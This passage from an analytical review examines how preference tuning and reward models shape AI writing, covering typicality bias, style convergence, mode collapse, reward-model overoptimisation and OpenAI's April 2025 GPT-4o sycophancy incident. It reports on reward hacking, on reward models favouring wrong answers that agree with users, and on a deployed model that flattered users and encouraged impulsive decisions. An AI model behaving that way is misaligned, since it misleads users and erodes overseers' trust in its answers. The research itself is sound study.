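The correlations were weak on average, between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute value, though they reached 0.2 to 0.4 for single models. Some were positive and others negative, so a reward model may favour one model's style and penalise another's. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models pick up the styles of the language models that wrote their training examples. The finding is sometimes relevant to typicality, but it can't confirm a preference for typical text, because subtracting the median removes most of what makes a text predictable to every model.

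Their other tests show that reward models can also favour confident answers and answers that agree with the user. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included an expression of doubt. Adding doubt to the correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases, even though the researchers had kept only questions that each model got right without the suggestion.

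The direction of the length bias depended on the reward model. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones, trained on data chosen to prevent this, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Correcting one learned preference can therefore create the opposite one.

### From raters to generated faces

Few studies follow a single bias from the raters through the reward model to the output. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, October 2026) does this for pictures of faces.

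Researchers told 47 participants that they would see AI-generated faces, but half of the faces were real photographs. The participants ranked the faces in sets of four and rated each one for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity. The researchers compared only the two real photographs in each set, so that flaws in generated images could not affect the result. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, whether the instructions asked about image quality or aesthetic preference, but the effect was stronger for aesthetic preference.

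The researchers then edited 40 facial attributes, one at a time, in 100 photographs and scored the results with five reward models trained on human preferences. In four of them, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score (0.49 to 0.68). The correlation was 0.30 in the fifth, ImageReward, whose developers had told raters to consider fidelity and agreement with the prompt. Two scoring models not trained on human preferences did not show this pattern.

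Tuning image generators on two of these reward models made the faces younger, more often female and, as measured by a separate classifier, more attractive. Attractiveness also varied less, though partly because the scores were approaching the top of the scale. In another experiment, the researchers asked PixArt-α, an image generator, for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the random starting noise to raise the reward. Despite the prompt, the average attractiveness of the results rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

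The study supports the general mechanism, in which a preference unrelated to the stated criterion passes from raters to the reward and narrows the output, but it doesn't support typicality bias in particular. In the study's closest test of the mere-exposure effect, participants were not significantly more likely to favour faces they rated as familiar. However, faces are a special case, and familiarity may work differently for sentences.

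### Does tuning make a model favour predictable text?

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters. If tuning made a model favour predictable text when it acts as a judge, its judgements could further narrow what the next model writes. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (September 2026), using two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr.

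Each checkpoint wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers measured predictability as the average surprise per token, where surprise is the negative log of the probability that a base model gives the token. The base model came from the other family, so it had no special familiarity with the writer's style. Each checkpoint then judged 200 pairs of stories from the other family. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to "A" or "B" as the better story, instead of asking for a written verdict, and averaged it over both orders of presentation.

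The last column of the table shows how this probability changes with each extra unit of surprise when length is held fixed. For this column, the researchers measured surprise with the base model of the family that wrote the stories. A negative number means the judge favours the more predictable story.

| Model | Surprise of its stories | Its preference as a judge |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.915 | −0.057 |
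| OLMo-2 after SFT | 9.2% lower | −0.048 |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | 7.0% lower | −0.064 |
| OLMo-2 final | 7.7% lower | −0.069 |
| Zephyr base | 2.105 | +0.024 |
| Zephyr after SFT | 24.9% lower | +0.023 |
| Zephyr after DPO | 24.0% lower | +0.076 |

Tuning made the stories more predictable in both model families but barely changed the judges' preferences. The largest estimated shift toward predictable stories was less than one percentage point. The estimates are quite uncertain because the study used ten prompts, and the researchers put the upper limit at 2.7 points for an average pair of stories and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

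This is good evidence against one version of the problem, in which a model that learns to write predictably learns to reward predictable writing to the same degree. It does not refute typicality bias in human raters, because the study tested neither human raters nor reward models trained on their choices. A tuned model asked "which is better?" differs from a reward model, which learns directly from preference data. The results also allow for a bias that predates tuning. OLMo-2's base model already leaned toward predictable stories, although Zephyr's did not.

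Other work suggests that finished models do have such a bias when they judge text. A 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues, cited by Nik Khah and Bahreini, found that language models give predictable text higher scores than people do. The two findings are compatible if the bias comes mostly from pretraining. Preference data labelled by a model, such as UltraFeedback, could then contain more typicality bias than data labelled by people.

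The results for the writers challenge Zhang and colleagues' account more directly. Raters' choices enter training mainly through preference tuning, so a strong typicality bias should make stories more predictable at that stage. But in both families, nearly all the change in predictability came earlier, at SFT, and the stories became slightly less predictable after DPO, the preference-tuning stage. The differences between the two stages are small, and DPO may have rewarded other features that offset the bias. Raters can also influence SFT if developers train on highly rated samples, as OpenAI did with text-davinci-002. Even so, there is no sign in these two families that preference tuning made the writing more typical in general.

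Nik Khah and Bahreini could not say whether the judges favoured predictability itself, because every pair compared stories from different training stages, and stories from later stages may also differ in quality. In a follow-up, they tried to produce pairs of similar quality from a single model. Asking the model for an improbable story did not make its stories less predictable. Raising the temperature to 1.3 did, but some of the stories no longer made sense. In one, a map shows a river that "hasn't existed for centuries", and a character then asks why the river is missing from the map. Some of the least predictable of the model's ordinary stories also had broken logic.

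The two researchers read eight of these pairs without knowing which story was which, and they preferred the more predictable story in six. Eight pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but differences in quality could also confound the HelpSteer estimate. If less predictable answers are more often incoherent, part of α measures a reasonable dislike of bad writing. Separating that dislike from a bias toward familiar text would require human ratings of unusual answers known to be good.

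## Do tuned models drift toward the average, or somewhere else?

In a 2026 essay for The Register, Claudio Nastruzzi made a strong version of the popular claim that tuned models write average text. He called the process "semantic ablation", after the surgical removal of tissue. *Semantic Ablation*, a web page that summarises the idea, describes three stages, in which the model replaces original metaphors with clichés, then swaps precise or specialist words for common synonyms, and finally forces complex arguments into predictable templates. According to the page, models learn to favour probable text, and RLHF and safety tuning push the output further "toward the center of statistical distributions".

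The claim that tuned models drift toward the average could mean that they write like the mean of all human writers, or that they write the text to which a base model assigns the highest probability. Tuning could also lead to a style that is neither average nor especially probable but happens to score well.

### Three destinations for a biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, with a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence with 60 heads is about 11 million times less likely, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, and together they come up 8% of the time. About 97% of sequences flipped with this coin have between 50 and 70 heads, so the most probable sequence is far from typical.

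Now suppose that someone scores each sequence by how often it switches between heads and tails. The best possible sequence alternates on every flip.

| | Heads | Switches |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over many sequences | 60 | about 48 |
| Most probable sequence | 100 | 0 |
| Highest-scoring sequence | 50 | 99 |

Moving every sequence toward any one of these destinations would make the sequences more alike. Lower variance therefore shows that output has narrowed, but finding where it has gone requires checking whether the centre has moved. If sequences gather around the mean, the count stays near 60 heads while the spread shrinks. Sharpening narrows the spread too, but it moves the centre. Squaring the coin's odds raises the chance of heads from 60% to 69%, and raising them to higher powers takes it toward 100%.

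In language, the most probable sequence corresponds to the text a base model rates as most likely, and the highest-scoring sequence corresponds to a style specific to the reward. Supervised fine-tuning on narrow examples can also teach a style that is neither typical of people nor especially likely under the base model.

The average may be a style that nobody uses. If half of a forum's members write 8-word sentences and the other half write 30-word sentences, the average is 19 words, which neither group writes. Tuning on these members' ratings could still produce 19-word sentences, depending on how they react to lengths other than their own. If approval falls with the square of the distance from a rater's preferred length, the average penalty is 121 for 19-word sentences and 242 for either group's favourite, so 19 words scores better. If approval falls in proportion to the distance, every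 length from 8 to 30 has the same average penalty of 11. If raters accept only sentences within 5 words of their preferred length, none of them accepts a 19-word sentence. A model trained on approval will therefore move to the average only when raters prefer a sure compromise to an even chance of getting their own favourite or the other group's.

### What rewriting does to human texts

The best-known evidence of convergence comes from *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. The researchers had three language models polish or rephrase 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all written before the release of ChatGPT. The meaning changed little. Across all the texts in the study, 87% of the similarity scores between an original and its rewrite were above 0.95.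 But the variance of a combined measure of writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, equivalent to a drop of 11% to 29% in the standard deviation.

The variance fell by a statistically significant amount in ten of the twelve combinations of model, instruction and text type in the main results. When Llama 3 corrected the syntax and grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111.

Sourati and colleagues also tracked about 780,000 stories, local news articles and abstracts published from 2018 onwards. In all three collections, variance trended down after ChatGPT's release, although it had already been falling in the abstracts. The share of texts that a detector attributed to AI helped predict later changes in variance for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news. The result for stories is fragile because the test estimated about 40 coefficients from about 60 months of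 data.

The study used GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B for the rewriting, all more than two years old when the journal version appeared. It has no base-model comparison, so it can't separate the effect of tuning from the effects of pretraining or the instruction itself. A human copy editor asked to polish 1,000 stories would probably make them more alike too.

Variance doesn't show where the rewritten texts end up, but a second experiment in the same study offers a clue. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess an author's traits from the original texts, then applied them to the rewritten versions. The errors tended to make writers seem older, more often male or Democratic, and less empathetic than they were. This suggests movement toward a particular kind of writer, but shrinkage toward the mean could produce the same pattern. A classifier has to choose a label even when a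 text contains no useful signal, and its default may be "older". If rewriting only erased the signals, more texts would receive that default label.

Changes in grammar are easier to interpret. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares human and model revisions of argumentative essays. People changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5% in most cases. The three models increased adjectives by 57% to 90% and cut pronouns by 40% to 60%. Even when asked for minimal edits, they increased adjectives by at least 40% and cut pronouns by at least 31%. The models shifted the whole collection rather than moving each essay toward its average, which would have added adjectives to essays with few and removed them from essays with many, leaving the total about the same.

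A defender of the averaging claim could reply that the relevant average covers everything the model has read, and that these essays were unusually personal. Answering that means comparing them with human writing of the same kind.

### Grammar in base models, tuned models and people

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) compared model and human writing in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, published in *PNAS* in February 2025. They began with 12,000 English texts in six categories: academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts. They split each text into two consecutive passages of about 500 words, gave the first to a model and asked for 500 more words in the same style. They then compared the model's continuation with the second passage. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters.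 After removing refusals and unusable answers, the researchers had continuations from all six models for 8,290 texts.

They counted 66 features of vocabulary, grammar and rhetoric, using a set developed by the linguist Douglas Biber. The tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "smiling at the crowd", at two to five times the human rate, and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives) at 1.5 to 2 times. GPT-4o used the passive voice without a named agent about half as often as people. The Llama base models were closer to the human rate on each of these features.

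These results are evidence against the idea that tuning moves models toward the human average. The base models started near the human averages for grammar, and tuning moved them away. Differences between genres can't explain the gap, because each continuation had a human counterpart from the same text. Larger models were no closer to human writing than smaller ones.

The comparison favours base models in one respect, since pretraining teaches models to continue passages. The base models didn't write just like people, either. A simple classifier could tell their text from human text about 75% of the time, and one small base model repeated the name "Deborah" 308 times in a single document. The comparison also covers all of Llama's tuning at once, so it can't show whether the style came from example answers or from the reward.

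If the ablation claim were right and models replaced rare words with common synonyms, the words they overuse most would be common ones. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. If those texts were about 500 words long, the model used the word at least 460 times per million words, which implies a human rate of about 3 per million or more. The tuned models overused some uncommon words but dropped others, including certain obscenities that they used less than a hundredth as often as people did.

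Sharpening alone, which favours the base model's most probable text, should usually make participial clauses and the word "tapestry" rarer, because most sentences have no participial clause and almost no noun phrase needs "tapestry". An exception is a word that is rare overall but the most likely choice in a particular setting, for example after "a rich". A model that kept producing such settings could overuse the word through sharpening.

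Other research also finds that base models come closer to human style. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 performed best overall, while some texts from an instruction-tuned GPT-3.5 scored nearly the same on dimensions where human texts vary. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which describes collections of machine-written English and Czech, also reports that base models do better. It finds no single "AI language", because each model shifts style in its own way.

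The benchmark also includes a real case of the coin problem. When GPT-3.5 ran in completion mode, where it continues a text instead of answering a user, its style was very close to human writing at a temperature of 1, which samples from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 0, which uses the same probabilities but always picks the most likely next token, its style was unusual enough to rank second to last.

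### The model as an average writer

The clearest evidence for drift toward the average comes from news writing. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, a 2024 study by Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues, found that six models wrote more sentences of 10 to 30 tokens than journalists did, while the journalists' sentences varied more in length. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) summarises the study as showing that human writers differed more from each other than from any of the models, as if the model were an "average" writer.

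However, those models were base models. If they did write like an average journalist, tuning was not the reason.

The distance test is also loose. Let σ² be the average squared distance between a human writer and the human mean. The average squared distance between two independent writers is then 2σ². A model's average squared distance from the writers is σ² if it sits exactly at the mean, and σ² + δ² if it sits a distance δ away. The displaced model is still closer to the writers than they are to each other as long as δ is smaller than σ. So a model could be nearly as far from the average as a typical human writer, and the test would still count it as average.

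### Why different companies' models converge

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports that models from different companies write similar answers to open-ended requests, which would be surprising if tuning gave each model an arbitrary style. The researchers gave 100 requests, taken from real conversations with chatbots, to more than 70 models and analysed 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered every request 50 times. On average, answers to the same request from two different models had an embedding similarity of 71% to 82%. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river, and a second cluster centred on a weaver.

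Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the similarity scores exaggerate the convergence. The original paper compared its scores with those for pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which were only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest averages between companies, and 20% to 32% of them scored above the 0.8 threshold the team examined. The original study's answers to the same request passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remained.

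The critics then used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. In 2,150 answers that the original researchers supplied, from 43 open-weight models, 90.2% mentioned a river and 3.3% mentioned weaving. In a new collection of 750 answers from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, 80.5% mentioned a river. So the answers had one dominant idea and many rare alternatives, instead of two main clusters. Time was also a favourable example for the original claim, because it was among the least varied of the twelve topics the critics tested.

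One dominant answer fits the mode better than the mean, because choices such as a river or a thief can't be averaged. But the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither study measured how often people choose it. The models are copying human frequencies if 85% of people would write about a river, but exaggerating them if only 40% would. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small survey but abandoned it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. Without results from the corresponding base models, it is also unclear whether tuning caused the concentration. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open and mention shared data and contamination with model-written text as possible explanations.

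Models can agree on ideas and still differ in style. Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier on grammatical and rhetorical features to pick a text's source from six models and a human. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing, and most of its mistakes confused two sizes of the same model. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews written by six newer models form separate clusters on a map of writing style. Four of the models, including GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek 3.2, lie further from the human reviews than the other two. The separation is more reliable than the distances, because the mapping method, t-SNE, preserves neighbourhoods better than the gaps between clusters. An article in Scientific American compares models' stylistic habits to idiolects, the ways of speaking particular to each person.

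The models share metaphors but have separate styles, which suggests that common training data make their ideas similar while each company's tuning makes their styles different. If all the models had moved to the average of human writing, their styles should have merged too.

### Elara, Elias and the most popular names

Character names are a convenient test because governments publish lists of the names people use. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Most stories had to include five pictured objects in a given order. Without any attempt to vary the names, two characters chosen at random from a model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average, the rate expected if the model chose evenly from about 14 names. A model's most common name accounted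 for more than a fifth of its characters.

The researchers compared the five most common character names in each language's stories with the five most popular names in a civil registry. Only French had a name on both lists. "Leo" accounted for 16.6% of the characters in French stories but 0.7% of births in the French records. None of the leading names in the English stories was among the 100 most popular in the US records. "Elara" was among the two most common names in all four languages. Other common names were specific to particular models, such as "Tiber" in stories by Gemma 3.

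The paper repeats the common explanation that raters' preference for familiar text pushes models toward "statistically average outputs". Its own comparison with the name registries suggests otherwise. A model that favoured the most common human names would call its English characters Mary or James.

Birth records are an imperfect standard, though, because novelists don't choose names the way parents do. A name that is rare in a registry can be common in fantasy fiction, so "Elara" might still be a likely name in the kind of story these prompts suggest. Human stories written from the same pictures, or stories from the models' own base versions, would be a better comparison.

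In another part of the experiment, the researchers told each model not to use the 20 names it had used most. The models moved further from real names instead of switching to popular ones. The share of English characters whose names appeared anywhere in the registry fell from 52% to 20%, and Gemma used "Hemlock" 44 times. However, the list of forbidden names may have acted as a request for unusual ones.

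The best evidence about the source of the habit comes from earlier work cited by Mozo Quesada and colleagues. In that work, Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. That model drifted toward the style of a particular set of examples, and the drift can be explained without any reward.

### Images that all look glossy

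The influence of a reward is easier to see in image generation. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025), presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2026, Chen, Hu and colleagues studied generators tuned to score well on models of human preference. They use "preference mode collapse" to mean these generators' tendency to give different prompts the same look, with similar faces, repeated layouts or overexposed lighting.

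In one of their examples, a generator given a prompt for a minimalist style produced an oily, heavily rendered image. A person scored it low because the style was wrong, but HPS-v2.1, a reward model trained on human preferences, scored it high. HPS-v2.1 tends to favour smooth, glossy pictures. When the researchers added "realistic" to the description used for scoring, the reward for the glossy image fell.

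This image matched what the reward model scored highly, not an average of the styles that people had requested, and human judges did not like it. The fault appears when different prompts produce similar images, so the researchers built a test of 3,200 prompts that specify identities, artistic styles, layouts and lighting conditions.

They also tried to change the destination by changing the reward. HPS-v2.1 scores an image by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the prompt. Chen and colleagues first kept the generator fixed and learned a correction vector b in the space of prompt embeddings. They added b to the prompt embedding to get e₊, subtracted it to get e₋, and rescaled both to length 1. The corrected prompt embedding is

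$$\tilde e = e_- + \omega\,(e_+ - e_-)$$

where ω is a number greater than 1 that controls how far the correction extends past e₊. They then trained the generator to match the corrected embedding instead of the original one. They report that the resulting images were both more varied and more popular with people than those from competing methods.

The result supports the idea that tuned generators drift toward what their reward model scores highly. If they were simply returning to the average image or to their own most probable output, correcting the reward model's bias should make little difference. However, the researchers present that bias as a hypothesis, and they designed both the method and the benchmark. The face experiments by Mannering and colleagues provide independent support, since tuning on a reward that favoured attractive faces made the generated faces more attractive.

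### Separating the mode from the reward

Tuning could move models toward the human mean, the mode, or styles specific to the training examples or the reward. The human mean has the weakest support. Only the study of news writing clearly supports it, and that study used base models, which had not been tuned. The fall in variance that Sourati and colleagues found fits all three. The river metaphor supports the mode, while the tuned models' grammar, the character names and the glossy images support styles specific to the training examples or the reward.

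In theory, too, tuning doesn't pull output toward the mean unless the reward favours compromise. With a KL penalty, the optimal model favours text that was already likely under the reference model, especially when raters have a typicality bias, and any other text that earns reward, including through quirks of the reward model.

Both pressures can operate at once, which helps reconcile findings that seem to conflict. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that tuning made stories more predictable to a base model, while Reinhart and colleagues found that it made grammar less humanlike. Text can become more probable as it moves away from typical human writing, just as a run of 100 heads is highly predictable but unlike a normal sequence of coin flips.

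To tell the two pressures apart directly, a researcher could collect answers of equal quality to one prompt and plot their log-probabilities under a tuned model against those under the model it was tuned from. If tuning only sharpened the distribution, the points would lie on a straight line with a slope above 1, and the answers would stay in the same order. Answers far above the line would be more likely than sharpening alone would make them. If these answers shared a feature such as jargon, participial clauses or the name Elara, that feature would belong to the tuned style. None of the studies described here made this comparison.

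The claim about semantic ablation is therefore partly right. Tuned models do reuse stock metaphors, and their rewriting can make different people's prose more alike. But "tapestry" and "Elara" are uncommon in ordinary writing, so they aren't examples of common words replacing rare ones. When such a model rewrites a draft, it may replace the writer's distinctive language with the model's own mannerisms.

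## What happens to qualities that the objective does not measure?

A quality is *measured* if more of it raises the score that tuning optimises. It is *protected* if something other than the score keeps it at an acceptable level, such as a constraint during training or a test before release. A quality that is neither measured nor protected is *exposed*. When developers tune a model on raters' approval, a confident tone is usually measured and the variety of answers is usually exposed. These labels depend on how developers set up the training, so a quality can be exposed in one model and protected in another.

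Economists have studied this problem in employment contracts. In a 1991 article, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered an employer who can measure a worker's performance on one task but not on another that competes for the same time. Teachers who are paid according to test scores, for example, have a reason to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the harder it is to measure performance on one task, the weaker the incentives should be for the tasks that compete with it, and that in some cases a fixed wage works best.

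The comparison with dividing up a working day holds for a language model only if something else is scarce. Within one answer, that may be length, since a sentence of praise takes the place of a sentence of detail. Across many answers, it is probability, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 and raising some means lowering others.

### When an omitted quality falls to its minimum

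Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, put the problem into mathematics. In their model, people value L attributes of the world, but the score given to an AI agent depends on only some of them. A shared constraint limits what the agent can achieve, so more of one attribute leaves less room for the others. Each attribute k also has a lowest possible value, b_k. If the score always rises with the attributes it includes, and optimisation settles at a final state s*, then

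$$s_k^{*}=b_k\quad\text{for every omitted attribute }k$$

If an omitted attribute ended above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and spend the shared resource this frees on a measured attribute, which would raise the score. The agent would therefore not yet have reached its best state.

An omitted quality can survive if any of these conditions fails. Training may stop early. Lowering the quality may make no room for what the score rewards; misspelling words, for example, saves no space. A measured quality may depend on the omitted one, so that both improve together. Variety also survives when all the good answers to a prompt earn the same reward, unless side effects of training, such as sampling noise, reduce it.

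Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two conditions under which this loss does serious harm, and prove that total value then eventually falls below any given level. The first is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The second is that moving the world far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can create the second condition, because each further gain in a measured attribute is worth less while the sacrifices in other attributes continue.

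Their illustration is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The score includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 3 each and the other two at about 6.4, for a true value of 18.8. Optimising the score first raises true value to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then lowers it to 14.1 as diversity and well-being fall to zero.

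The loss stops at zero because these attributes can't usefully go lower, so the example is milder than the theorem. Variety in a language model also has a minimum, reached when the model gives the same answer every time. How much harm that does depends on the prompt.

### Ten units of effort

A smaller example shows why the damage is easy to miss. Suppose tuning can divide ten units of effort between polish (p) and specificity (s). Readers need both, so the text's true value is √(ps), but the score measures only p.

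| Polish (the score) | Specificity | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0 |

The score and the true value rise together until polish reaches 5, so a developer who checked at that point would conclude that polish is a good proxy. The next three units of polish reduce the true value by only 1 point, but the last two reduce it by 4.

Now suppose a rule keeps specificity at 4 or above. The optimiser can then raise polish only to 6, which gives a true value of 4.9. The floor doesn't need to be precise, because any floor from 1 to 9 leaves a true value of at least 3, compared with 0 without one.

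### Why variety is so easily exposed

Reward models score answers one at a time, with no penalty for repetition, so sixteen copies of a story that scores 0.90 get a higher average reward than sixteen different stories that average 0.89.

A careful rater may notice when a single answer lacks accuracy or candour. Variety is a difference between answers, so even a rater with perfect judgement cannot assess it from one answer. Comparing answers in pairs helps little, because the rater records which is better, not how much they differ. A lack of diversity across prompts is even harder to notice, since raters seldom see answers to different prompts side by side.

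*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) treats mode collapse as one case of a wider problem, in which a system fails while every measurement in use looks normal. During training, the reward improves, the KL divergence settles and each output scores well, but the loss of variety shows only across many outputs. The reasoning is sound, but the paper reports no experiment on mode collapse. Its main statistic is that 19 of 36 publicly documented AI incidents triggered no alert. Those incidents come from court documents, regulators' filings, company reports and the press, and include invented legal citations and outages. They can't show how often mode collapse goes unnoticed.

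The closest thing to data is a case that Bajaj takes from Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*. Bajaj reports that accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. This is a single case from a deployed system, not a tuning experiment. Bajaj also discloses that Pandey labelled incidents for Bajaj's reliability check, so the two papers are not fully independent.

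Bajaj also overstates the difficulty. The paper calls a failure "structural" when no calculation on the available signals could reveal it, and "incidental" when a suitable measurement exists but nobody has deployed it. Mode collapse is incidental by these definitions, although the paper describes it as structural. Developers could sample several answers to each prompt and compute any of the usual measures of variety, but they don't, so variety can be lost unnoticed. Some reinforcement learning methods already draw a group of answers to every prompt, which makes the data available during training.

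### Over-optimising a reward model

Optimising for a score can erode the qualities it omits, even if it measures the others perfectly. A learned reward model also makes errors in scoring the qualities it does include, and optimisation favours text that scores too high because of those errors.

Stiennon and colleagues had seen this with human labellers, but collecting enough human judgements for a detailed curve was too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices, then optimised a language model against each proxy. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

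They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score R followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

Here a sets how fast quality improves at the start, and b sets how soon the proxy's errors outweigh the gains. Their values differ by method. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/(2b). If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula based on experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

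Random error alone does not explain the fall in quality. Suppose a proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any gain in the score is then a gain in quality and the rest is noise, so quality rises more slowly than the score but does not fall. A fall requires systematic errors, such as rewarding a feature that accompanies quality in ordinary answers but not in extreme ones.

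Larger reward models and more preference data both raised gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxy reward models were hardly better than chance. In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

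The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and related methods, using GPT-4 to judge quality. Adding a correction for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

Recent work asks how far it is safe to optimise with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the average gain in true quality, Δ, obeys

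$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2qM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of preference comparisons and q the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two quantities in the brackets is smaller sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

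Because of the logarithm, extra data helps only slowly. If q is 0.1, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million increases the useful KL budget from about 5.3 to 12.2 and the greatest possible gain by only about half. Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root-logarithmic form with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

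In both studies, true quality is the score a large reward model gives to one answer at a time. Even a proxy that matched this score exactly would not measure variety across answers, so optimising for it could still reduce variety. More preference data can therefore correct errors about measured qualities, but it can't add a quality that the labels never recorded.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains both problems with one idea, that a reward is a compressed version of what people want. An omitted quality falls to its minimum only if it competes with the measured ones and optimisation continues long enough. Developers have some control over both conditions, so the paper goes too far when it calls reward hacking the inevitable consequence of optimising a compressed reward.

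### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

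The objective had therefore measured candour at least in part. Candour lost ground because each signal's effect depends on the weights of the others, so a modest change in weights can reverse a model's behaviour. In an invented example, an agreeable answer scores 1 point below a candid one on the primary signal and 2 points above it on user feedback. With a weight of 1 on the primary signal and 0.4 on feedback, the candid answer leads by 0.2. If the feedback weight rises to 0.6, the agreeable answer leads by 0.2. When the reference model gives the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, that increase lowers the optimal share of candid answers from 88% to 12%.

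User approval is also a means to an end, because a thumbs-up matters as a sign that the answer helped. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an extreme case of confusing the two. In its main example, a proxy gives a small reward for an intermediate step. The agent that maximises this proxy stays at that step and never pursues the real goal, because reaching the goal would be followed by a long period without reward. A single chatbot reply has no such sequence of steps, so the result applies only loosely to GPT-4o.

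OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in a trial seemed to like the model. None of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed those impressions against the favourable results and released the update.

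The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. If training makes answers more agreeable because users approve of agreeable answers, the change will look like an improvement in a trial that measures approval.

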